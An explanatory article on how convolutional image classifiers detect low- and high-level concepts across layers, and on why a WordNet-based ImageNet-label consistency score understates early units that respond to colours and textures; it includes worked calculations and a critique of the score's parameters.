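# Low-level and high-level concept detection in convolutional networks, and why ImageNet-label consistency scores understate the lower layers

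## Units, layers and labels in a convolutional network

A convolutional neural network analyses an image by passing it through a stack of layers, each with filters that respond to patterns in the output of the layer below. The network learns these patterns in training, usually by learning to classify labelled photographs, so researchers have to examine a trained network to find out what it responds to. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the modern form of this work to 2014, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published ways of visualising the filters inside AlexNet, a network from 2012. Researchers have since examined many networks one filter at a time by collecting the images that each filter responds to most strongly.

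In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) scored each filter of VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, by how closely the object labels agree across the images that activate it most strongly. A filter that responds to birds scores 0.17, while one that responds to yellow objects scores 0.05. Yet a person shown nine of these images for each filter can tell at once what both respond to. The yellow filter's low score is partly due to the labels, and understanding why requires knowing what a filter computes and what a label covers.

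### What a unit computes

A computer stores a colour photograph as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer takes a stack of grids and produces a new stack. Each new grid comes from one filter, a small block of learned weights that spans a few neighbouring positions in every input grid. The layer applies the same weights at every location. Each filter is a *unit*, which many papers call a neuron and some call a channel. The grid of values that a unit produces for one image is its *activation map*.

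Write q_j(x, y) for the value at location (x, y) in the j-th grid of the layer below. The value of unit u at that location is then

a_u(x, y) = max(0, b_u + Σ_j Σ_(s,t) W_u,j(s, t) · q_j(x + s, y + t))

where the inner sum runs over the positions that the filter spans, the outer sum runs over all the grids below, and b_u is a learned constant. Taking the maximum with zero (an operation known as ReLU) discards negative totals.

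The weights can be quite easy to interpret. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in the classifier InceptionV1 that responds to curves of a particular orientation. A 5 × 5 block of weights connects it to an earlier, cruder curve unit, and the strong positive weights in that block lie along the shape of the curve. Activity of the earlier unit at those positions raises the later unit's value, while activity at positions with negative weights lowers it.

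Activation maps become coarser with depth. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, 2014) studied AlexNet-style networks in which the first convolutional layer has 96 units with maps of 55 × 55 values, and the fifth has 256 units with maps of 13 × 13. Each value in a deeper map therefore depends on a larger patch of the input image. The patch that can affect one value in a unit's map is the unit's *receptive field*.

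The size of a unit's receptive field follows from the architecture. AlexNet's first filters span 11 × 11 pixels and move four pixels at a time. A pooling step then keeps the largest value in each 3 × 3 group of neighbouring values, so one pooled value can depend on a square of the image 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels wide. The same calculation gives a width of 195 pixels at the last pooling layer, which is most of the width of the image.

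These figures are upper bounds, and in deep layers the region that affects a unit's activation is much smaller. Zhou and colleagues measured this region by taking the images that activated a unit most, covering each with a small patch at about 5,000 positions, and recording how much the activation changed each time. Averaged over the images, the region in the network trained on ImageNet was about 18 pixels across after the first pooling step, close to the theoretical 19, and about 70 pixels across after the last, where the theoretical size is 195.

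### Collecting the images that activate a unit most

A deep unit's inputs come from other units, which take their inputs from still others, so its weights are hard to interpret directly and most studies start from images instead. The researcher chooses a set of images, runs each one through the network and records the unit's activation map. The researcher then reduces each map to a single number, often its largest value, ranks the images by that number and uses the top-ranked images as evidence of what the unit detects.

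Researchers can choose how many of a unit's most strongly activating images to keep. Dong and colleagues kept the top 1% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, or 500 images per unit. Zhou and colleagues showed people 60, cropped to the active region. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) rank single locations in the activation maps instead of whole images, so one photograph can appear in the collection several times through different regions. They note that a larger collection includes weaker activations and may reveal more of the concepts a unit responds to.

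Images that activate a unit weakly can look different from those that activate it strongly, even when the unit detects only one thing. For the curve units of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found that the images with the strongest activation reliably showed curves at the expected angle, while images with moderate activation showed poorer curves or curves at other angles. The image set also limits what can be found, so a collection of indoor photographs will not reveal a unit that detects waves.

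### What an ImageNet label covers

The image set is very often ImageNet, because its photographs come with labels. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe how they made the standard version. It has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, exactly 50 for each class. Each image has one label, and the label names one class of object. (With only 50 validation images per class, no class can supply more than a tenth of a unit's top 500.)

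ImageNet's makers gathered candidate images for each class from search engines and showed them to paid workers with a definition of the class. They asked the workers only whether each image contained an object of that class, and several workers voted on each image. When the makers later checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five errors.

An image can pass that test and still show many things its label omits. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, estimate that 15% to 21% of the validation images show objects from more than one ImageNet class. In their most extreme example, a photograph labelled "mouse, computer mouse" also shows objects from at least 11 other classes, including a keyboard, a monitor and a desk. A unit that responded only to keyboards could easily have this picture near the top of its list, and the label would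 count as evidence that it detects mice. Kisel and colleagues also dispute the low error rate. For example, tigers have their own class but make up a significant portion of the class "tiger cat", which is defined as a cat with a striped coat.

ImageNet's classes leave out colour, texture and material almost entirely. Of the 1,000 classes, 120 are dog breeds. Others include vehicles, tools, foods, instruments, some places such as valleys and lakesides, and a few parts of larger objects, such as the car wheel and the space bar. "Velvet" names a material, but there is no class for yellow or striped. A banana and a school bus can be the same colour, but their labels don't reflect this.

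The classes take their organization from WordNet, a database of English that groups words by meaning. Each meaning has its own entry, a *synset*, with a definition and a set of synonyms. The bird called a crane and the machine called a crane are separate synsets and separate ImageNet classes. WordNet links each noun synset to more general ones, so tabby leads to cat and eventually to animal. These links form a tree in which related classes are close together. Russakovsky and colleagues chose the 1,000 classes so that none is an ancestor of another.

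The WordNet tree also provides broader labels for each image without new annotation. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) checks every ancestor of each ImageNet class against a list of 55 general concepts, such as plant, tool and vehicle, and gives every image of the class the labels that apply. These labels all name broader kinds of thing. The ancestors of "banana" don't include "yellow", because WordNet orders the classes by what they are rather than how they look. Bananas and school buses are both yellow, but the only ancestors they share are near the top of the tree and about as general as "object".

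### Low-level, mid-level and high-level concepts

"Yellow" and "bird" are usually described as concepts at different levels. Dong and colleagues class colours and textures as *low-level* concepts, shapes and attributes such as "shiny" as *mid-level*, and objects and their parts as *high-level*. These levels are unrelated to height in the WordNet tree, where higher entries are more general. "Persian cat" and "animal" are therefore both high-level concepts, although "animal" is higher in the tree.

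Two years later Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019), in a shorter paper under the same title, repeated the definition with the word "roughly" in front of it, and the caution is fair. Zhou and colleagues had divided the same range into six steps:

- simple elements and colours, such as horizontal lines or blue
- materials and textures, such as wood or a square grid
- regions and surfaces, such as road or grass
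- object parts
- objects
- scenes, such as a kitchen

A horizontal line is at the bottom of this scale, though it could also be called a shape, which Dong and colleagues class as mid-level. Grass has no obvious place in their scheme, and neither do scenes, which most later work treats as high-level.

A single unit can sometimes be classed as either low-level or high-level. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assigned concepts to units automatically, using images annotated with everything from colours to scenes. For one unit in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, their program returned "crosswalk", where a human annotator had written "horizontal lines". Both descriptions fit a crosswalk. The borders between levels are therefore conventions, and a finding about the middle of the scale may depend on which convention a study adopts, although a colour is lower-level than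 a bird under all of them.

### Level, number of concepts and name

Three properties of a unit are distinct: the level of the concept it responds to, whether it responds to that concept alone, and whether a person can name the concept. People can easily mistake a unit that responds to a low-level concept for one that responds to a mix of concepts, or a unit whose concept they can't name for one that responds to nothing in particular.

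Zhou and colleagues had people judge all three. Paid workers looked at 60 images that strongly activated a unit and wrote down a common theme, which became the unit's name. They then marked the images that did not fit the theme and placed the theme on the six-step scale. The share of fitting images is the unit's precision. Around 60% of the units in every layer had a precision above 75%, although the themes ranged from mostly lines and colours in the early layers to many more objects and scenes in the late ones. On this evidence, early units are about as likely as late ones to have a single subject. However, a unit with one subject that nobody recognises would fail this test, because workers can mark the misfits only after finding a theme.

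Olah and colleagues report a family of early units in InceptionV1 that they call high-low frequency detectors. Each responds when one side of its receptive field contains fine detail and the other varies smoothly, as happens at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. The pattern is simple and low-level, and each unit responds to one orientation of it. But these units confused the researchers at first, because the pattern has no everyday name and few people would have guessed it.

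Another unit in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. These are all high-level concepts with names, but they do not add up to one concept. To test whether the unit was detecting some subtle resemblance between cats and cars, the researchers generated images that activate it strongly. These images contained whiskered faces, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts is a *polysemantic unit*. Bağcı and colleagues say such units are frequent in modern networks and give the usual explanation that a layer has fewer units than there are concepts to represent, so some units have to represent several.

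Polysemantic units are easy to overlook when a method gives every unit one name. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit may match several concepts, but they keep only the best match. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) describes this as a limitation of their approach.

Dong and colleagues give the single-concept property a definition in their 2019 paper. The consistency of a unit n with a concept c is the probability that an image contains c, given that the image activates n:

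consis(n, c) = Pr(image contains c | image activates n)

The value depends on the image set, because a unit can respond to one subject in one set and several in another. The paper describes a unit that responds to parrots among ordinary photographs but to quite different things among adversarial images, which are photographs slightly altered to make the network misclassify them.

In the formula, c doesn't have to be an object. If c is "yellow" and the images are ordinary photographs, VGG-16's yellow unit should score very high. But with ImageNet labels, c can only be an ImageNet class, and the 2017 paper presents its score as a combined measure of a unit's level and consistency. A low score can therefore mean that a unit responds to many unrelated things, or only that it responds to a colour.

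## Why early layers respond to colours and textures shared by many classes

Units that respond to colours and textures are most common in a network's early layers, and units that respond to objects are most common in its late layers. An early unit can detect only simple patterns because its input comes from a small patch of the image and has passed through few filtering steps. Training also favours patterns that help with many classes, because all the later units depend on the same early units.

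### The size of the patch

In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) studied VGG-M, an ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers. They report that its receptive fields are 7, 27, 75, 107 and 139 pixels wide. As with AlexNet, these sizes follow from the network's design, which Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014) published in *Return of the Devil in the Details*.

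Suppose that each value in a layer's input depends on a patch r pixels wide, and that neighbouring values are d pixels apart in the image. A filter that spans k values in each direction then has a receptive field of

r + (k − 1) · d

pixels, because the first value covers r pixels and each further value adds d. If the filter moves s positions at a time, its own outputs are s · d pixels apart. For the image itself, r and d are both 1.

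| Step | Values spanned (k) | Positions moved (s) | Input spacing (d) | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 6 × 1 = 7 |
| Pooling | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 + 2 × 2 = 11 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 11 + 4 × 4 = 27 |
| Pooling | 3 | 2 | 8 | 27 + 2 × 8 = 43 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 43 + 2 × 16 = 75 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 75 + 2 × 16 = 107 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 107 + 2 × 16 = 139 |

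Chatfield and colleagues state only that pooling halves the size of the maps. The reported field sizes are correct if each pooling step covers 3 × 3 values. The last three filters are smaller than the first, but each adds 32 pixels to the field because neighbouring values in its input are 16 pixels apart in the image.

VGG-M takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, so a 7-pixel patch covers about a thousandth of the image's area, while a 139-pixel patch covers more than a third. A 7-pixel patch can hold a plain area of colour, an edge, a corner or a few fine stripes. It can hold a whole object only if the object is no wider than about a thirtieth of the image's width. At this size, part of the edge of a banana has almost the same pixels as part of the edge of a school bus.

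However, small patches contain some evidence about the class. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019) describes BagNets, deep networks that process each small patch separately and add up the evidence. With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, the correct class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes for 80.5% of images, about as good as AlexNet. With 33 × 33 pixels, the figure was about 87.6%. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods* (2021) lists a 50-layer BagNet that reached 70.0% with patches 9 pixels wide.

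Each of these BagNet results combines many patches, so no single patch had to identify the object. Even so, a 9-pixel patch is only two pixels wider than the receptive field of a first-layer unit in VGG-M, so a small receptive field can't be the only reason that first-layer units respond to edges and colours. A BagNet also analyses each patch with dozens of layers, whereas a first-layer unit has only one.

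### The number of filtering steps

A first-layer unit computes only one weighted sum of its pixels. If its weights are positive on the left and negative on the right, it responds to an edge that is bright on the left. If the bright side is on the right, the sum is negative and the unit outputs zero. No choice of weights would make one such unit respond equally to both edges.

InceptionV1 overcomes this limit in its second layer. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sorts the 1,056 units of the network's first five layers into families and examines how each layer combines the units below it. Most first-layer units are either *Gabor filters*, which respond to edges at one orientation, or colour-contrast units, which respond where a colour meets its near opposite, such as blue beside yellow. The Gabor filters usually come in pairs with opposite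 weights. Some second-layer units add the two members of a pair and so respond to an edge whichever side is dark. The second layer's filters span only one position, so this new ability comes from the extra layer rather than from a wider filter.

In the third layer, about a quarter of the units respond to single, longer lines, and others respond to tiny curves, corners and textures. The fourth layer combines curves into small circles and lines into triangles. It also has units that respond to the absence of colour. Nearly all the large weights of such a unit are negative and come from units that detect colours, so the network has to detect colours before it can detect black and white. By the fifth layer, some units respond to fur, eyes, very small heads and the boundaries of objects, while others still respond to simple arrangements of colour.

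Olah and colleagues call their families of units ad hoc, and they spent only a few minutes on many units. They found many fifth-layer units hard to classify. Some seemed partway to detecting an animal's body part but still responded to many other things.

Zeiler and Fergus (preprint 2013, published 2014) had already found a similar progression in a network much like AlexNet, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They took a unit's nine strongest activations and traced each one back to the pixels that caused it. For each activation, they set every other value in the layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse, using a record of which positions had supplied the largest values in each pooling step. The result looks like a piece of the original photograph showing only the parts that contributed to the activation.

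In these pictures, second-layer units responded to corners and to edges combined with colours. Third-layer units responded to textures such as mesh, and to text. Some fourth-layer units responded to dog faces or birds' legs, and some fifth-layer units to whole keyboards or dogs. Zeiler and Fergus showed a random subset of units and described them by eye. They also checked the method on three photographs by covering one part at a time with a grey square. A fifth-layer unit's activity dropped sharply when the square hid the structure that its reconstruction had shown.

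The first layer doesn't always contain the simplest patterns. According to Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Gabor filters and patches of colour are so common there that researchers who find anything else tend to suspect a software bug. But *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) describes a network without pooling layers in which Gabor filters appeared only in the third layer. Layer numbers are therefore a poor guide for comparing networks of different designs.

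### Why training favours shared patterns

Training changes each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the network's errors. An early unit affects those errors only through the later units that use it. Olah and colleagues conclude that training creates a feature only if features in later layers use it. They suggest, for example, that units that detect high-low frequency patterns exist because the next layer uses them to detect object boundaries.

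Specialised early units would also be a poor use of the network, because VGG-M has only 96 units in its first layer and 1,000 classes to distinguish. If each of those units served one class, more than 900 classes would have none. A pattern that helped with a single class would also be useful for only about one training image in a thousand, whereas edges help with nearly every object. Fur falls between these two cases because it helps with many classes, but far from all. Yosinski and colleagues count 218 mammals among the 1,000 classes, and Olah and colleagues link InceptionV1's fur units to the many dogs in ImageNet.

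Yosinski and colleagues note that the same first-layer patterns appear in networks trained without any labels. Those networks have no classes to learn, so sharing between classes can't explain why they learn these patterns. Edges and patches of colour are probably useful for representing photographs whatever the task, and therefore useful for many classes. Sharing between classes is a better explanation for somewhat later patterns such as fur, which seem to depend on what the network has to classify.

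Sadeghi (2018), in *Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, took the 100 images that most activated each unit of VGG-16 and counted how many belonged to each ImageNet class. The top images for early units came from many classes, and units whose top images came from few classes became more common with depth. Sadeghi calls the early units "multi-faceted" and takes the spread of classes as a sign that the images themselves differ. That inference is doubtful, because photographs from fifty classes can all contain the same edge.

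### Testing early layers on classes they have not seen

If early features are useful for many classes, they should work for classes that the network never saw in training. Yosinski and colleagues tested this by splitting the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two sets of 500, A and B, and training an eight-layer AlexNet-type network on each. They copied the first n layers of the A network, froze them, added new layers on top and trained only the new layers on B. If the combined network classified B as well as one trained on B from the start, the copied layers were as useful for the new classes as for the old.

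Freezing part of a network can itself hurt its performance, so a control used frozen layers from the B network. The experiment was repeated for every n from 1 to 7 and with four different random splits.

The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Networks with one or two layers copied from A came very close to the original B network's accuracy of 62.5%. Copying three layers caused a slight loss, and copying four to seven caused larger ones. But the control networks also lost accuracy when three to six layers were frozen, especially four or five, because the new upper layers could not relearn how to work with the frozen ones. This explains most of the loss in the middle of the network, while the loss at the sixth and seventh layers was mainly due to features specific to A's classes.

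A random split makes the test easier because it puts similar classes in both halves. ImageNet has 13 classes of cats, from tabbies to cheetahs, and each half receives six or seven of them on average, so a unit for cat faces learned on one half would help with the other too. Yosinski and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 551 man-made classes in one group and 449 natural classes in the other. By the last copied layer, accuracy had fallen by 25 percentage points, compared with 8 for the random split.

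In another test, the early layers kept their random starting weights. Accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers and was close to chance with three or more, although the network with three may have failed because of its training settings. So although early features are general, the network still has to learn them.

The experiment tests whole layers, so a layer could transfer well even if a few of its units are class-specific, as long as its other units detect features useful for recognising the new classes.

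### What probes find at each depth

Another way to compare layers is to test how well a simple classifier, called a *probe*, can recognise a concept from each layer's output. The researcher freezes the network and trains the probe to predict whether the concept is present, using a weighted sum of the layer's values.

Zeiler and Fergus trained classifiers of this kind to recognise the 256 object categories in the Caltech-256 dataset. Accuracy was 24.6% using the first layer, 46.0% using the third, 65.6% using the fifth and 71.7% using the seventh. Guessing would give about 0.4%, so even the first layer contains a fair amount of information about objects, spread across units that each respond to something simpler.

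In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), Konz, Godfrey and colleagues compared an object concept with a low-level one. They trained copies of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on a tenth of ImageNet and placed probes at several depths. The object concept was "snakes", defined by ImageNet's 17 snake classes. The low-level concept was the high-low frequency pattern, fine detail beside a smooth area, for which they collected the ImageNet images that most activated the InceptionV1 units documented in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021).

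Accuracy for snakes rose steadily with depth. Accuracy for the high-low frequency pattern was highest in the middle layers and comparatively low in the earliest and latest ones. The pattern is simple, but detecting it requires comparing two textures, which the first layer can't do. Konz and colleagues suggest that the last layers merge the pattern into concepts closer to the labels.

They also estimated which training images had most influenced each snake probe. These images showed textures typical of snakes for a probe on an early layer, and whole snakes for probes on deeper layers. The same label can therefore correspond to a texture at one depth and an object at another.

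These curves are rough evidence. The test set for the high-low frequency pattern had only 20 images, so one image changes the accuracy by five percentage points. Snakes also have an advantage in the late layers because the network trained on snake labels, so an object without a label might not show the same steady rise. Since a probe uses all the units in a layer together, its success doesn't show that any single unit responds to the concept.

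### Class-selective early units and colour units in late layers

A few early units do respond mainly to one class. In VGG-M, Rafegas and colleagues found a second-layer unit selective for digital clocks and a third-layer unit selective for cardoons, plants related to the artichoke. But only about 5% of third-layer units showed fairly strong selectivity for classes, and the first two layers showed almost none.

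The clock unit's receptive field is 27 pixels wide, too small to contain most clocks. The unit probably responds to a detail that few other classes contain, perhaps the lit bars that make up the digits. Olah and colleagues describe a similar case in InceptionV1's fifth layer. An automatic labelling method had matched one unit most closely with cats, but the unit appears to detect whiskers that point left. A unit can therefore look like an object detector when it responds to a low-level pattern that occurs mostly in one class.

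There are also exceptions in deeper layers, where some units still respond selectively to colour. Rafegas and colleagues classed 40% of VGG-M's first-layer units as colour-selective, along with 30% in the second layer and about 20% in deeper layers. Colour helps the network classify images. When they removed it from a set of test photographs, VGG-M's error rate rose from 27.5% to 51.1%. The network had trained on colour photographs, so part of this increase may reflect how unfamiliar the grey ones were.

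Textures remain important in late layers. Zeiler and Fergus show a fifth-layer unit whose top nine image patches seem to have little in common. The reconstructions show that the unit responds to the grass in the background, while the objects in front vary.

### Sparse features in early layers

Some early units respond to several low-level patterns at once. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) looked for these patterns with *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that learn to express a layer's activity as a sum of a few *features* from a large set. A feature can combine several units, and one unit can contribute to several features. Gorton trained the autoencoders on the five layers of InceptionV1 that Olah and colleagues had surveyed.

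One second-layer unit, left unclassified in the survey, split into features for brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. A fifth-layer unit that responded most strongly to boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur. Gorton also found features for curves at orientations that no single unit covers, filling gaps in the network's best-studied family of units. These are selected examples, and Gorton says the paper makes no systematic case for a general trend.

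Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, had already found signs of the same mixing in an early layer of another network, a ResNet-50. Combinations of units responded more predictably than single units, and the improvement was largest when the researchers judged the images by colour.

Features can also span several branches of a network. From its fourth layer onwards, InceptionV1 splits each layer into parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Gorton trained autoencoders on all the branches together and found many features spread across several, having first assumed that each would stay within one. Curve features were among the most concentrated, with up to about 80% of their weight in the branch with 5 × 5 filters. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*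 (2025) extends this work with examples of features spread across layers, but leaves an overall account of the network to future research.

The early features in these studies are still gradients, colours, curves, boundaries and fur, which fits the general account of early layers, but each early unit does not always detect just one such pattern. An early unit's most activating images can come from many classes because its pattern is common, because it responds to several patterns, or for both reasons.

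## How to compute a consistency score from ImageNet labels

A count of the classes among a unit's top images, such as Sadeghi's, treats ten breeds of dog the same as ten unrelated objects. The score that Dong and colleagues proposed in 2017 also takes into account how closely the classes are related. It requires only the network, the labelled ImageNet validation images and WordNet, and the calculation has four steps:

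1. Rank the 50,000 validation images by how strongly they activate the unit, and keep the top 1%.
2. Work out what share of these 500 images belongs to each class.
3. Give every pair of classes a similarity between 0 and 1, using their distance in the WordNet tree.
4. Average the similarity over all pairs of the 500 images.

### The class distribution

The number used to summarise each activation map affects which images rank highest. The maximum favours images where the pattern is strong in even one small spot. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses the mean, which favours images filled with the pattern.

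If 50 of the 500 images have the label "tabby", the share of that class is 0.10. The shares of all 1,000 classes make up the *class distribution* p. They sum to 1 because each image has exactly one label. Dong and colleagues (2019) instead define each entry of p by whether an image contains the class, which single labels can only approximate.

### Why plain entropy is not enough

The usual measure of how widely a distribution spreads is its entropy:

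H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

Entropy is zero when all the images come from one class and rises as they spread over more classes. Dong and colleagues call entropy the natural choice but reject it because it ignores how the classes are related. They compare a unit that responds to various breeds of dog, perhaps because it detects dog faces, with one that responds to cats and dogs, perhaps because it detects fur. They consider the dog-face concept higher-level. But if each unit's images are spread evenly over ten classes, both units have an entropy of 3.32 bits, and so does a unit whose ten classes have nothing in common.

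The class selectivity index of Rafegas and colleagues, also from 2017, has the same limitation. A value above 0.6 means fewer than 40 classes activate the unit, and more than half the units in VGG-M's fifth layer score that high. The index doesn't show whether those classes are related, such as 30 breeds of dog, or unrelated.

### From WordNet distance to similarity

The distance d between two classes is the number of links on the shortest path between them in the WordNet tree. Two breeds with the same parent are 2 apart, one link up and one link down. In the diagram that Dong and colleagues use to explain the method, a Persian cat and a wolfhound are 4 apart. The similarity of classes i and j is then

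a_ij = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ²)

where σ is a constant that controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The 2017 paper sets σ to 1. A class has a similarity of 1 with itself, and two classes with the same parent have a similarity of exp(−2), or about 0.135. At a distance of 3 the similarity is 0.011, and at 4 it is 0.0003. The score therefore gives a cat and a dog almost no credit for both being animals, and in practice only classes with the same parent count as related.

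Anyone repeating the calculation has to check how their software counts distance. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2018), which Dong and colleagues cite in an earlier edition, defines path length as the number of links plus one. With that definition, a class would be at distance 1 from itself, so its similarity with itself would be only 0.61.

The researcher should also measure distance between WordNet entries rather than between words. Resnik (1995), in *Using Information Content to Evaluate Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy*, found that a program comparing words rated "tobacco" and "horse" as very similar, because "horse" is also slang for heroin. Using the WordNet entry attached to each ImageNet class avoids this problem.

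### The score and a worked example

Putting the similarities into a 1,000 × 1,000 grid A gives the score:

p^T A p = Σ_i Σ_j p_i p_j a_ij

If we draw two of the 500 images at random, with replacement, the chance of drawing class i and then class j is p_i p_j, so the sum is the average similarity of the two classes drawn. Ecologists use the same kind of sum to measure the diversity of a community, with species in place of classes. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) defines *Rao's quadratic entropy* as the expected dissimilarity of two individuals drawn at random. If dissimilarity is one minus similarity, Rao's measure is one minus the consistency score.

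Take a unit whose 500 images are spread evenly over ten dog classes, 50 images in each, and suppose that all ten breeds have the same parent. Each share is 0.1. The sum has 100 terms:

- In 10 terms, both draws give the same class. Each contributes 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.01, for a total of 0.10.
- In 90 terms, the draws give two different breeds. Each contributes 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.135 = 0.00135, for a total of 0.12.

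The score is 0.10 + 0.12, or about 0.22.

One divided by the score gives an effective number of classes. *The maximum entropy of a metric space* (2019) explains this for the case where different kinds count as wholly dissimilar. The score is then the chance that two draws match, and its inverse is the average number of pairs one must draw to get a match. Ten equally common kinds give an inverse of ten, so ecologists treat it as an effective number of species. With similarities included, the ten dog classes have an effective number of about 4.5. The bird unit that Dong and colleagues scored at 0.17 has about 6, and the yellow unit at 0.05 has about 20.

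### The highest possible score and the score of a random draw

A unit that responds only to dogs scores 0.22, the highest score possible under these settings. With only 50 images per class, the chance that two draws give the same class is at most 0.1. No ImageNet class is an ancestor of another, so two different classes are always at least 2 links apart and have a similarity of at most 0.135. The score therefore cannot exceed 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.135 = 0.22. The bird unit's 0.17 is more than three-quarters of this maximum.

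The other extreme is a collection of 500 images drawn at random from the whole validation set. Two draws from this collection give the same image with probability 1/500, or 0.002, and different images of the same class with probability about 0.001. The expected score is therefore about 0.003 before counting related classes. Even if every class had ten others with the same parent, counting them would add only about 0.0014.

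The limit of 50 images per class also lowers the scores of very narrow units. If a unit detected Persian cats perfectly and responded to everything else at random, its top 500 would contain all 50 Persian cats and 450 images from other classes. The cats would contribute 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the rest about 0.003, for a score of about 0.013, roughly a quarter of the yellow unit's. A real Persian cat unit would probably rank other cats next and score higher. Still, a unit that covers about ten closely related classes can score much higher than one that detects a single class exactly.

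### What changes with σ and the number of images

The table compares four hypothetical units, each with 500 images spread evenly over a different set of classes. "Sibling" classes have the same parent. In the mixed case, each cat class is 4 links from each dog class. The unrelated classes are far apart.

| Classes among the top 500 | Entropy | Score, σ = 0.5 | Score, σ = 1 | Score, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
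| Ten sibling dogs | 3.32 bits | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Five sibling dogs and five sibling cats | 3.32 bits | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Ten unrelated classes | 3.32 bits | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Twenty sibling dogs | 4.32 bits | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.63 |

With a small σ, only identical classes count, so the score has the same weakness as entropy. With a very large σ, all classes count as the same and every unit scores close to 1. Values in between give the order Dong and colleagues wanted, with dogs above the mixture of dogs and cats.

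Changing σ can also reverse the order of two units. With σ = 0.5, the unit for ten unrelated classes scores twice as high as the one for twenty dogs, but with σ = 1 the dog unit scores higher. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) warns ecologists that different similarity matrices can likewise produce opposing results. It also suggests judging a similarity value by the effective number of species it gives for a community split equally between two species. For two breeds with the same parent, σ = 1 gives about 1.8 and σ = 2 gives about 1.2. Neither is clearly wrong, so a study should state its σ and check whether its conclusions hold for other values. The 2019 paper by Dong and colleagues doesn't state σ, so its average scores for whole layers may not be on the same scale as the bird unit's 0.17.

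The maximum score also depends on the number of images kept. With the top 100 instead of the top 500, one class can fill half the collection, and the maximum rises to 0.57. With the top 2,500, it falls to 0.15. The random score also falls, from 0.011 for 100 images to about 0.001 for 2,500. Scores from collections of different sizes are therefore not comparable. Switching to the larger training set would not raise the maximum much if the researcher still kept 1%, because each class would still make up about a thousandth of all the images.

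### Uneven distances in WordNet

The formula also assumes that every WordNet link represents the same difference in meaning. Jurafsky and Martin call this assumption inappropriate, because links deep in the tree often seem to represent smaller differences than those near the top. Resnik adds that some parts of the tree, such as biological categories, are much denser than others. Two similar animals may therefore be several links apart, while two rather different tools share a parent.

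With σ = 1, this can change a score considerably. Suppose a unit responds to ten dog breeds, two from each of five groups, and breeds in different groups are 4 links apart. Its score is 0.11, half that of the unit whose ten breeds share a parent, although a person might describe both as dog units.

Resnik compared link counts with human ratings of how similar two nouns are. Over 28 pairs, ratings based on link counts had a correlation of 0.66 with the human ratings. Resnik's own measure rates two nouns as more similar the rarer their most specific shared category is in a large collection of text. Its correlation was 0.79, while ratings from a second group of people had a correlation of 0.90. A measure that uses the logarithm of the path length did better than Resnik's on the same pairs, but worse on a larger set. Simple link counts are therefore a weak guide to similarity, but a suitable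 transformation of them may work well. Resnik did not test the transformation that Dong and colleagues use.

### What the volunteers judged

Dong and colleagues checked the score against human judgement. They drew 2,000 random pairs of VGG-16 units and asked five volunteers which unit in each pair consistently represented the higher-level concept. The volunteers, who did not know how the score worked or what the study was for, saw the nine images that activated each unit most, with the important regions highlighted. Their choices matched the score in 83.65% to 88.6% of pairs, depending on the volunteer, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

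The question combined consistency with concept level. The bird and yellow units each have one clear subject, so neither is obviously more consistent. A volunteer would choose the bird unit because its concept is higher-level, and the score also ranks it first. This counts as agreement, but it is not evidence that the score measures consistency. A better test would compare units at the same level, such as a bird unit and one that responds to both cats and cars. The study's percentages don't separate same-level pairs from pairs at different levels.

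In 2017, Dong and colleagues called the score LC, for level and consistency. In the 2019 paper they kept the formula but called the result the "consistency level" of a neuron, which no longer refers to the level of the concept. The volunteers' answers support the older name better, because they show that the score reflects a mixture of level and consistency.

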